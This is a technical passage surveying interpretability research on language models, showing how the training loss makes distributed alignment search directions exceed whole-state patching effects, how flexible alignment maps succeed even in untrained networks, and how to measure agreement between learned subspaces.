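The network and the inputs fix the range of possible effects, but the training loss determines where in that range a learned direction ends up. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the source's answer. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026), for example, uses this loss to train a single DAS direction as a robustness check on its activation patching results. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the answer becomes more probable, so a direction with three times the effect of the whole state gets a lower loss than one that reproduces the whole state's effect.

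If the loss is instead the squared difference between the patch's effect and the effect of replacing the whole input, it penalizes overshooting as much as falling short by the same amount.

CDAS, a variant of DAS that Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026, also changes only the loss. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the patched run's next-token probabilities and the source run's. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ, so making an answer more probable than it was on the source input raises the loss. Bao and colleagues chose this loss because they thought that maximising a probability makes steering prone to overfitting.

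If the concept changes the state along one line, the difference of means finds the direction of Δ. In the example above, replacing the state along that direction has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole state, and so does replacing it along w. Only directions between the two have a larger effect, and nothing in either method favors those directions.

### Results just before the output

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks from six published collections, including the 29 CausalGym tasks, 15 grammatical constructions from Kumon and Yanaka, film-review sentiment, facts from RAVEL and indirect object identification. The fourteen models have between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, and none is instruction-tuned. They excluded combinations of task and model that had too few test pairs or no clear effect of the input, which left 1,168.

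Their first site was the last layer's state at the last token. Everything that affects the prediction passes through this state, so copying all of it has the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this the *total effect*. They trained one direction there with each loss, using the same three random starting points, and measured its effect on held-out pairs.

With cross-entropy, the learned direction exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some single direction could clearly do so. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. With squared error, the effect was a median of 3.0% away from the total effect, and with CDAS the median was 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect, depending on the model. Training with cross-entropy for ten passes over the data instead of one gave similar results, so incomplete training does not explain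 the large effects. Since the models, pairs and starting directions were the same, this is strong evidence that the loss determines the size of the effect.

The theory also predicted the largest effect of a single direction from the angle θ, which was computed before any DAS training. The median error was 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model. Gemma-2-9B was an exception, with a median error of 28%, largely because it compresses its final scores with a nonlinear function. Tanyel and Ayvaz excluded it from this check after seeing its results.

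Of the 28 cases where cross-entropy did not produce an excess, 27 came from Kumon and Yanaka's tasks on words such as "ever", which need a licensing word like "no". The base answer in these tasks was always "ever", and the models gave it a median probability of about 0.005. A direction could have raised the log odds greatly by making "ever" even less likely. But "ever" was already so improbable that this would hardly have changed the cross-entropy, so DAS did not use that part of the available effect.

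A single direction can also have less effect than replacing the whole state when different pairs need different directions. Suppose the first pair has w = Δ = (1, 0) and the second has w = Δ = (0, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1 on each, but no single direction has a mean effect above ½. On indirect object identification with twenty names, the best single direction had less than the total effect in every model. DAS with 16-dimensional subspaces exceeded the total effect on this task as well, by 13–60%.

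The excess does not seem to shrink in larger models. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared three sizes each of Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama. From the smallest size to the largest, the ratio of cross-entropy DAS's effect to the total effect grew by a median of 16–29% per task, though most of the growth came at the largest size.

### A second feature, and new inputs

DAS may change the output more than whole-state patching because the pairs differ in something besides the concept. If that extra difference moved the output towards the base's answer, whole-state patching would include it and DAS could correctly leave it out, as in the "and" network. The number-agreement pairs in CausalGym can differ in this way, because they can change the noun as well as its number, from "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these tasks so that only the number changed. DAS still exceeded the total effect in all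 84 combinations of task and model, by about as much as before (medians of 1.20–2.14 times the total effect, against 1.17–2.09). Changing only the noun moved the output by 0.00 times the total effect on average. This rules out the change of noun as the explanation, but the test cannot separate number from other features of the plural form, such as its spelling.

The excess also remains on new inputs. When DAS was trained on some sentence templates and tested on others, its effect exceeded the total effect in all 13 cases of indirect object identification with two names. On new RAVEL prompts, it exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where an excess was possible. Testing on held-out pairs detects a direction that has memorised particular names or cities, but a shift that raises the log odds for every input also works on new inputs.

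Larger changes in the input did make a difference. On Kumon and Yanaka's out-of-distribution test set, the median effect of DAS was 0.45 times the total effect, and a sentiment direction trained on film reviews produced 0.83 times the total effect on other templates. In about half of these cases, a clear excess was no longer possible with the test pairs. In the rest, DAS usually still produced a clear excess. Success on unseen sentences therefore supports the claim that a direction generalises, but it doesn't show that the size of its effect comes from the network's ordinary computation.

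### Results inside the network

At earlier layers, a single token position usually carries only part of the total effect, so Tanyel and Ayvaz had to measure whole-state patching at every site. They used 78 of the tasks in six models of up to about a billion parameters, and trained one DAS direction with cross-entropy for each part of the sentence at every second layer. Changing the input affected 18,221 of these sites. At 16,489 of them, about 90%, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching, by a median of 0.14 times the total effect.

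Patching one position could understate what the network does there if later layers respond fully only when two parts of the sentence change together. So they also measured how much each site added when patched along with one other part of the sentence, and used whichever value was larger as a stricter reference. DAS still exceeded it at 15,998 sites.

DAS had a significant positive effect at 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had none, even in its best case. Most of these effects are small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect and nine in ten below 0.43, but they would still mislead someone who assumed that the network uses the concept at every site with a DAS effect. One possible explanation is that a second feature at the same site cancels the concept's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect, which was close to zero at these sites. Their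 reply covers what the site passes on to the output, but the site could still hold a trace of the concept.

### The role of attention

Just before the output there are no attention heads left, so the excess comes entirely from the angle between w and Δ. Inside the network, much of it comes from attention. A head at the last token computes a score for each token in the text from that token's hidden state, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If a is the gradient of one token's score with respect to its state, whole-state patching changes the score by a·Δ. The best single direction changes it by ½(a·Δ + |a||Δ|), which is the earlier formula with a in place of w. A learned direction can therefore raise the score even when a·Δ = 0 and the real change of input leaves the score unchanged.

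Attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, so a moderate rise in a token's score can greatly increase its weight. A token with 1% of a head's attention gets 50% once its score rises by about 4.6. The head then copies information from a position that contributes almost nothing on ordinary inputs.

To measure how much of the effect depends on changes in attention, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches while holding every later attention weight at its value in the base run. Freezing attention removed 58% of the summed excess of DAS over whole-state patching, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. At the 4,300 sites, it removed 75% of the DAS effect. On CausalGym and related tasks, it removed a median of 57–72% of the DAS effect for negative polarity and filler–gap constructions ("I know what the uncle grabbed"), but only 16–26% for agreement. So for subject–verb number,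 most of a learned direction's effect does not depend on changing where the heads attend.

### Aiming at the site's own effect

Changing the loss also works inside the network, but only with the right target. With a squared error aimed at the total effect, the learned direction's effect still exceeded that of whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 times the total effect, compared with 0.11 for cross-entropy. With CDAS, effects also remained at 3,720 sites where whole-state patching showed none. Both losses train the output to match the source run, but a single site inside the network often contributes only a small part of that change.

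When Tanyel and Ayvaz used squared error to train a direction to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, the learned effect stayed close to that target. Across sites, the learned effect rose by 0.91 for each increase of 1 in the whole-state effect, with an intercept of zero. The difference of means, which is not trained on the output, gave a slope of 0.88 on the tasks where it applies.

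Even an untrained direction can change the output more than replacing the whole state. On those same tasks, the difference of means had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient direction had 0.93 times. The untrained direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times the effect. Training on cross-entropy matters because it leads the search towards directions of this kind.

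Training a direction to match the effect of replacing the whole state at a site removes the inflation, but it doesn't identify which direction carries the concept. In the two-dimensional example, the directions of Δ and w are 45° apart and have exactly the same effect. In a state with thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can have the same effect.

### The CausalGym ranking

Arora and colleagues took each method's best effect in any part of the sentence at each layer, then averaged these effects over layers. In Pythia-1b, DAS scored 10.74 in log odds, linear probes 3.66, the difference of means 3.17 and random directions 0.03. They suspected that DAS led partly because it was the only method trained on the output. So they adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, replacing the two answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", and computed selectivity from effects instead of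 accuracies. Selectivity was 4.24 for probes, 3.34 for DAS and 3.09 for the difference of means. On this measure, DAS beat probes only in the three smallest models.

Their appendix also reports whole-state patching under the name "vanilla". One task uses pairs such as "No athlete …" and "The athlete …", and the model must choose between "any" and "some". On this task in Pythia-31m, DAS scored 5.16 and whole-state patching scored 2.09. The selectivities were 0.66 for DAS and 1.93 for whole-state patching.

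Tanyel and Ayvaz divided all the published scores by those of whole-state patching. The median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size, and DAS exceeded whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size. The six other methods together did so in 112 of 1,740. On selectivity, the median ratio for DAS was above 1 only in the two smallest models. As the theory predicts, only DAS, which is trained to produce a larger effect, reliably exceeds the whole state, so a ranking of methods by effect size partly reflects the loss each was trained on.

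Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in the released code, which swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs. It made no difference on ten tasks, but on the other 19 it caused some patches to copy the wrong token. They corrected it and reran the five smallest models they had tested. On the 19 affected tasks, the difference of means rose from 0.58–0.78 to 0.96–0.98 times the whole-state score, and probes reached 0.96–1.00. DAS stayed at 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score. This strengthens the case that a method that copies only what the network computes should score about the same as replacing the whole state.

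For the "any" task in Pythia-1b, Arora and colleagues described information about negation moving from "No" to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching on a rebuilt map supported this path. But at "No" in layers 6 to 8, DAS produced 1.1–1.4 times the total effect, while whole-state patching produced at most 0.06 times. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of the DAS effect. Someone reading only the DAS map would place the information at "No" for several layers after it had moved elsewhere.

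### The 109.8% sentiment score

Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that one DAS direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8%, where 100% means fully reproducing the effect of switching the input. Their code patched the direction at every token position of one layer. Replacing the whole state at those positions scores exactly 100%, because earlier layers can affect the output only through that state.

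The excess over 100% is uncertain. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code on seven models with three random starting points each. Pythia-1.4b scored 114.7%, but its uncertainty range was 85.0% to 137.4%, given only 22 to 28 test prompts per model and after allowing for the choice of the best layer. The range also included 100% in five other models and was entirely below it in one. Pythia-410m scored 198.8%, and its range included 100% only because of a small-sample correction that Tanyel and Ayvaz chose after seeing the first result. The code also trained the direction only at the adjective, so the loss never acted on the site that produced the published score. This example therefore supports their theory much less than the large experiments do.

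### What accuracy conceals

IIA does not measure the size of an effect, so it can hide an excess over whole-state patching. If whole-state patching already flips every answer, a direction with three times its effect gets the same score. Just before the output, DAS had significantly higher accuracy than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 cases where its effect exceeded the total effect. Inside the network, it had higher accuracy at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites with an excess, with median accuracies of 0.33 for DAS and 0.16 for whole-state patching. Reporting IIA instead of log odds hides some of the inflation but does not change the direction that causes it. A direction with a higher IIA than whole-state patching may still have an inflated effect, because the loss can also raise IIA.

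### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check for any learned direction, whatever method produced it:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and take the larger contribution as the reference.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the loss selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
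3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the site for the concept.

In every case, they also repeat the learned patch with attention frozen. Apart from the runs that choose the other part of the sentence, the check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. Most of the examples below use Qwen2.5-0.5B and the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", where the patch should make the model call the film terrible. The last row uses a sentence about a doctor that ends "and I felt very". All effects are multiples of the total effect.

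| Site | Whole-state reference | DAS | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last token, just before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

At "sweet" in layer 8, DAS and whole-state patching give similar results. At "cherished", almost nine-tenths of the DAS effect disappears when the attention weights are held fixed, leaving about the same effect as whole-state patching. The result at "very" is the hardest to explain, because the learned direction has a considerable effect, most of which does not run through attention weights, while whole-state patching has no effect.

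### How far the result reaches

The work is a recent preprint. The proof assistant Lean has verified its first-order theorems, but this doesn't cover the measurements on trained models. The theory is also less accurate inside the network than just before the output. It ranked sites by their excess only moderately well (mean rank correlation 0.62), and DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. The comparison between DAS and whole-state patching doesn't depend on the theory, because both effects are measured. But inside the network it covers only single directions, mostly in small models, with a few tasks in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The reference could also miss an effect that the network produces only when three or more parts of the sentence act together.

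The numbers concern interchange interventions and do not apply to ReFT or steering. A DAS patch along one direction copies part of the difference between the base and source states, so it cannot move the state further than the distance between them. LoReFT has no such limit. It also has no source state whose effect could serve as the reference, so an effect larger than that of replacing the whole state would have to be defined differently.

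The check also cannot decide whether a direction represents the concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that whole-state patching cannot settle the dispute between Makelov and Wu, since a direction with an excess might still reveal a causal structure that the network has but does not use on these inputs. In the earlier examples, the check wrongly passes the mixed direction in the three-unit network, which has a ratio of exactly 1 but works through a dormant unit. It also wrongly flags the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 Small, which has a ratio of about 1.14 but passed the other checks that Makelov and colleagues ran.

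## Do learned subspaces also succeed in networks that cannot do the task?

Besides using whole-state patching as a reference for one site in one network, researchers can apply DAS to a network that cannot do the task. An untrained network, whose weights are still at their random starting values, cannot identify an indirect object or choose the right verb form, so it has no variable that it uses for either task. If DAS scores high in that network, the same score in a trained network is weak evidence that the learned subspace corresponds to a variable the network uses.

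How much evidence a DAS success provides depends on how often DAS also succeeds in networks that don't use the concept. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that a network uses the concept by the ratio of DAS's success rate in networks that use it to its success rate in networks that don't. If DAS always succeeds in networks that use the concept, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.25 when DAS also succeeds in 80% of the others, and by 20 when it succeeds in 5% of them. Random networks help to estimate this rate of false successes, because researchers can generate as many as they like and know in advance that these networks don't use the concept.

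An untrained network still carries information about its input because random weights scramble a sentence without erasing it. This is why Hewitt and Liang's probes could predict parts of speech from random representations. A trained edit can combine this information with what the edit itself has learned.

The evidence on ordinary linear DAS in random networks is limited. Makelov and colleagues found a strong direction with DAS in a random MLP, but only that one layer of GPT-2 Small was random, and the attention heads around it still worked as usual. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite the original DAS paper and CausalGym as evidence that methods of this kind sometimes score above chance on random models. A score slightly above chance would mislead few people, but their own experiments show that near-perfect scores are possible in random networks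 if the edit is flexible enough.

### Replacing the rotation with any invertible function

Sutter and colleagues replace the rotation in a DAS patch with an alignment map, φ, which can be any invertible function. To patch a base state b with a source state s, they compute φ(b) and φ(s), replace some coordinates of φ(b) with the corresponding coordinates of φ(s), and apply φ⁻¹ to the result. This is DAS when φ is a rotation and ordinary neuron patching when φ leaves the state unchanged.

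They prove that with no limit on φ, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, provided that the network meets some mild conditions. The two-neuron network for "and" illustrates the construction. It outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, and its four possible inputs give these states:

| Number | Input | Hidden state | h₁ + h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
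| 1 | false, false | (0, 0) | 0 | false |
| 2 | false, true | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | false |
| 3 | true, false | (0.94, 0.34) | 1.28 | false |
| 4 | true, true | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |

An odd algorithm for "and" first checks whether the two inputs are equal and stores the result in a variable, SAME. It then answers "true" if both SAME and the first input are true. The algorithm is right on all four input pairs, although neither neuron computes SAME.

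Let φ send the state of input number i to the pair (i, i), so that either coordinate alone identifies the input. Copying the first coordinate from source j into base i gives the pair (j, i). If j and i differ, no input produces this pair, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused hidden state. With source 1 and base 3, SAME is true in the source and the first input is true in the base, so the algorithm answers "true", and φ⁻¹ can send (1, 3) to an unused state with a sum above 1.8, such as (1, 1). With source 2 and base 4, SAME is false and the algorithm answers "false", so φ⁻¹ can send (2, 4) to an unused state with a sum below 1.8, such as (0.5, 0.5).

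Of the 12 mixed pairs, three need a state that gives "true" and nine need one that gives "false". Infinitely many states give each answer, so this φ reaches an IIA of 100%. This φ is a lookup table into which we wrote the algorithm's answers. The general proof builds a similar table layer by layer.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The inputs can be numbered one by one. This holds for text, because every text is a finite string of tokens.
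2. Different inputs have different states in every layer. If inputs 2 and 3 had the same state, no map could tell them apart.
3. From every layer, some state leads to each possible output. Because networks are continuous, nearby states lead to the same output, which leaves an endless supply of unused ones.
4. The network is large enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own coordinate in the right order, with one to spare in each layer.
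5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that an untrained transformer satisfies the second assumption with probability one if its weights are drawn from a continuous distribution and rounding is ignored. Roughly, two different inputs can produce the same state only if some weight takes one exact value, which has probability zero.

An untrained network fails the fifth assumption. The theorem needs this assumption because φ⁻¹ undoes φ when the source and base are the same input, so the output is the same as it would be without the intervention. In the example, this happens only for the four unmixed pairs. Even if the network answered all four inputs wrongly, a lookup table could still produce the algorithm's answer for the 12 mixed pairs. An IIA measured on swaps between different inputs therefore need not depend on whether the network can do the task.

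The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists. It doesn't show that gradient descent can find it from a limited number of examples, or that a map found this way would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting and run experiments to see what training finds.

### Comparing pairs of objects

Their main test was a version of the task on which the original DAS paper had found a variable for whether the left pair is equal. The network takes four objects as input, each a list of four random numbers, and must output true if the left and right pairs are both equal or both unequal, and false otherwise. It had three layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate after training.

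Sutter and colleagues compared neuron patching, rotations and a non-linear map made from a reversible neural network, whose layers can be run backwards exactly. With rotations, the IIA for the two equality variables was substantially lower in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer non-linear map, it was close to perfect in all three layers. Whether the equality variables appear easiest to find early in the network therefore depends on which map is used.

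In untrained networks, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80% at the first layer in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing. As training went on, simpler maps came to perform as well as the most complex one.

Memorisation cannot explain this result, because the test used held-out inputs made of fresh random numbers. The map itself had presumably learned to compare objects. It trained on 1.28 million interventions, more than the roughly 1.05 million examples used to train the network it was supposed to explain. A map with this much capacity could read the objects from the scrambled state, work out whether they match, and write a state that the remaining random layers turn into the right answer.

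The flexible maps did not fit a third algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity. When trained on 1,000 interventions, the map fitted over 99% of them, but when trained on the full 1.28 million, it fitted no more than 55%.

The trained network still held the information in principle, since 1.28 million random inputs all had different states, but it had compressed much of that information into tiny differences. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same equality values were about 0.0003 apart and the closest with different values about 0.015 apart, compared with 0.085 and 0.16 in the original inputs. So the map failed on a variable that the network had almost discarded, which suggests that even a flexible map can discriminate to some extent in practice.

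### Indirect objects in untrained language models

The second test used indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. As in the GPT-2 experiments, the variable records whether the repeated name came first or second. Only the 160M and 410M models learn this task.

At the middle layer, non-linear maps reached perfect IIA in untrained models of all four sizes. In the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which still fail the task, IIA was lower than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the states of these small models come to vary mostly along a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the relevant information. IIA is therefore a poor guide to whether these models can do the task.

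Pythia-410M starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the untrained model. A four-layer map did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000. One- and two-layer maps became perfect later in training, and rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's accuracy. This suggests that training gradually arranges the state so that simple maps can use it, and that at earlier checkpoints the complex map performs the part of the computation that the network has not yet learned.

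### New sentences with old names

No sentence appeared in both the training and test data, but the names did. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the Pythia-410M experiment with separate sets of names, the untrained and trained models no longer gave the same result:

| Map | Names in the test | Untrained model | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear | Seen in training | Near-perfect IIA | Near-perfect IIA |
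| Rotation | Seen in training | Not near-perfect | Near-perfect IIA |
| Non-linear | New | No alignment found | Perfect IIA |
| Rotation | New | No alignment found | Reasonably high IIA |

The likely explanation is that in an untrained model the map has to learn separately, for each name, which state makes the model output that name. The map would then resemble the codebook in the ReFT paper, where one edit stored up to 256 arbitrary answers. A trained model already has a general way to copy a name from the sentence, so the map only needs to change which name the model copies.

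Testing the map on new inputs is therefore useful only if those inputs include new versions of whatever the map could have memorised. The objects in the equality task were also new, but the map still scored over 80% in a random network. The task's only answers were "yes" and "no", so the map could learn two kinds of output state that worked for every object.

The same patterns mostly held across five Pythia-410M models trained from different random seeds. One model never learned the task, and another learned it but had a low IIA even with a complex map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they had not tuned the map's training well enough in that case, so failing to find a good map is also uncertain evidence.

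### The dilemma about linearity

Rotations gave more informative results than complex maps, but choosing them means assuming how networks store concepts. DAS may miss variables that the network uses if this assumption is wrong, but without it researchers can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They note that it revives the debate about complex probes, which remains unsettled despite several proposed remedies, including control tasks.

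There is some evidence that some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, studied by Csordás and colleagues, that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. Each symbol has its own direction, and the size of the value along that direction records the symbol's position. If a symbol occurs twice, the network stores both positions along the same direction. Copying the value along that direction would copy both positions at once, so no choice of direction can separate them.

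Other examples are less of a problem for DAS. Language models can encode the days of the week on a circle, but DAS can patch the two-dimensional subspace that contains the circle. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. That may be partly because most of the searches used linear methods.

### What later layers can read

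Geiger, Icard and Harding treat the theorem as a stronger version of an old argument in the philosophy of mind. They don't reply to it by insisting on linear maps, even though Geiger and Icard helped to develop DAS. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical states and a program's states is allowed, then calling something a computer means very little. Many philosophers thought that requiring the mapping to preserve cause and effect would solve the problem, but the theorem shows that this requirement is not enough.

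Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that, in a minimal sense, such a network implements every algorithm that solves its task. With the right map, a researcher can control its output exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that this kind of implementation may explain very little, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases.

Their example is a child who can judge whether two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces, show the same relation. If she does this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, she was not using a general variable for "same". Similarly, the untrained Pythia model's variable for name order failed when the names changed.

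Linear maps have a justification besides convenience, because if a linear function can read a value from a state, later parts of the system can probably use that value easily. In a transformer, each attention head and each MLP neuron starts by taking weighted sums of the state's coordinates (after rescaling them). The next layer can therefore read a value stored along a direction in one step, but it probably cannot directly use a value that only an eight-layer map can extract. On this view, choosing linear maps is a claim about the network that could be false.

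Geiger, Harding and Icard also mention that Huang and colleagues found variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would behave on variants of a task, for example if a price were given in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. But Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction to vary between kinds of systems and tasks, and they think researchers will have to deal with shapes more complex than straight lines.

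### How much do linear maps rule out?

No linear map can align the odd algorithm with the two-neuron network. A linear patch changes the base state by an amount that depends only on the difference between the source and base states. That difference is (−0.94, −0.34) both when input 1 is the source for input 3 and when input 2 is the source for input 4, so the patch must change h₁ + h₂ by the same amount in both cases. The first case needs the answer "true", which requires the sum to rise by more than 0.52. But the second needs "false", which requires it to fall by at least 0.08.

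The same contrast appears in a larger network whose algorithm was known. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three pairs of objects, in which the answer is "true" if the second pair match and at least one of the other pairs match. One algorithm, And-Or-And, checks whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third pairs both match, then returns "true" if either holds. Another, And-Or, checks whether the first or third pair match, and separately whether the second pair match. They trained one network to store And-Or-And's variables in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to store And-Or's. They then froze the weights and fitted maps for both algorithms in each network.

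| Algorithm built into the network | Rotation: built-in algorithm | Rotation: rival algorithm | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference |
| And-Or | about 100% | about 65% | 100% for both |

This experiment gives the clearest evidence that linear maps restore some meaning, because the right answer was known. But the training put the variables in individual neurons, which guaranteed that a rotation could find them, so the experiment cannot show how well rotations would work if the network stored its variables non-linearly. The rival algorithms also scored well above the 50% that an edit with no effect would get, so a researcher who tested only the wrong algorithm might have taken its 75% for partial success.

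Rotations may also miss variables in networks trained normally on this task. During training, the IIA for And-Or-And with simple maps rose and then fell in the last two layers, while the IIA with non-linear maps stayed near perfect. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network may first store the variables linearly and later switch to a non-linear form.

In Pythia-410M, rotations did not fit the untrained model well, despite having a lot of freedom. The patches replaced half of the 1,024 coordinates, so choosing the subspace meant setting about 262,000 numbers. The poor fit is evidence against the view that linear DAS can install anything, although the rotations sometimes reached an IIA above the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues take these cases as a sign that a linear map may also "learn the task". They lean towards the linear hypothesis because rotations tracked the model's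 accuracy, but say they cannot formalize this intuition. Linearity doesn't remove the earlier problems either, since the direction in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP and the directions with more effect than whole-state patching were all linear.

### More than one perfect explanation

Even a very strict limit on the map doesn't guarantee a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports experiments on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers tested every group of neurons as a possible location of an algorithm's variables, without rotating anything.

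The only two candidate algorithms tested for XOR both reached an IIA of 100% in the same network, each at several different groups of neurons. The search was then reversed, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting them. Many parts reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single part often had several valid interpretations.

Patching neurons is a special case of patching with a linear map, so restricting DAS to linear maps cannot by itself make an explanation unique. But rival explanations are unusually hard to rule out in these networks. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are at most 16 pairs of base and source for each variable, and each pair has only two possible answers, which gives a wrong algorithm few chances to fail. Tests with many names, templates and unseen inputs should rule out more rivals, but may still leave more than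 one.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that researchers could give up on uniqueness and ask only that an explanation predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. It also suggests that they could adopt stricter criteria or require several kinds of evidence. The first option, which is close to what Geiger, Harding and Icard propose, is enough for steering a model, but it doesn't support the claim that a subspace is the model's own concept rather than one of several that work.

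### Using random networks as a statistical test

A set of random networks can serve as a formal test. The researcher creates m networks with the same architecture and random weights, runs the whole DAS search on each, and counts the number k that score at least as high as the trained network. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would rank this high with a probability of about (k + 1)/(m + 1). If all the random networks score lower, this probability is 5% with 19 networks and 1% with 99.

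The search has to be the same in every network. If a researcher tries ten layers and three subspace sizes and reports the best score, each random network must get the same 30 attempts, because the best of 30 scores will be higher than a typical one. Each network must also get the same number of training examples and, if the researcher keeps the best of several random starts, the same number of starts. This takes a lot of compute for large models. Sutter and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one graphics processor for all their Pythia experiments, but the largest current models are thousands of times bigger.

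A DAS search could fail on a randomly initialized network simply because the network's states may be very different in size from those of a trained model. Rescaling the random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did for their MLP, avoids this problem.

A trained network that hasn't learned the task is often a better comparison than a random one. It already distinguishes names from other words and common strings from rare ones, so those abilities can't explain a higher score in the fully trained model. Pythia makes this comparison easy because its developers released checkpoints from throughout training. With Pythia-410M, a researcher could compare the final model with a checkpoint from before step 3,000, using the same map and new names. If the scores were equally high, DAS would have found nothing that the model needs for the task.

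## Do learned subspaces agree with probes, mean differences and dictionary features?

Besides testing DAS on random networks to see whether it succeeds too easily, researchers can compare it with other methods on the same network. If a probe or a difference of means finds nearly the same direction as DAS without using the output of a patched run, the direction probably isn't an artifact of training on that output. Makelov and colleagues compared their DAS direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream with one calculated from attention scores and found a cosine similarity of 0.78.

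Interpreting a score like 0.78 requires knowing what two unrelated directions would score and how much two sound methods should differ.

### Measuring agreement

The cosine similarity of two unit vectors is their dot product, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The sign of a direction v doesn't matter for a patch, because replacing v with −v leaves (v·s − v·b)v unchanged.

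For two random directions in d dimensions, the squared cosine averages 1/d, so a typical cosine is about 1/√d. That is 0.036 in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small (768 dimensions) and 0.016 in Llama-3.1-8B's (4,096 dimensions). A cosine of 0.2 is therefore far above chance in a large model.

Subspaces are harder to compare, because the rows of a learned rotation are arbitrary within their span, as in LoReFT. Suppose one DAS run in a three-dimensional space learns the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another learns (0.71, 0.42, 0.57) and (0.71, −0.42, −0.57). The cosine between the first rows is 0.71, and between the second rows −0.42. But rotating the second run's rows by 45° within their plane gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), which produce exactly the same patches but have cosines of 1 and 0.6 with the corresponding rows of the first run.

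Principal angles do not depend on this choice. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of R₁R₂ᵀ. In the example, the cosines are 1 and 0.6, because both planes contain (1, 0, 0) and their remaining directions are 53° apart.

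The squared cosines average (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. This average could also measure the overlap between two LoReFT runs, where its chance level is r/d. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the chance level becomes max(p, q)/d when the subspaces have p and q dimensions. Two random planes in three dimensions would average 0.67, so the planes in the example agree no better than chance. In 768 dimensions, 0.68 would be about 260 times the chance level.

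The same paper shows that the raw score can be misleading. It compared the span of a cluster of dictionary features with the spans found in autoencoders trained from other random seeds. The score was 0.683 for GPT-2, where chance is 0.592, and 0.274 for Pythia-6.9B, where chance is 0.029. Chance is high for GPT-2 because its cluster spans 455 dimensions, and subspaces that large overlap heavily even when they are unrelated.

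Even these chance levels may be too low, because they assume that every direction is equally likely. Hidden states usually vary much more along some directions than others, and methods fitted to the states tend to find those directions. If two methods returned random directions within the same 100-dimensional subspace of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, a typical cosine would be 0.1 instead of 0.016.

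### Five directions for sentiment

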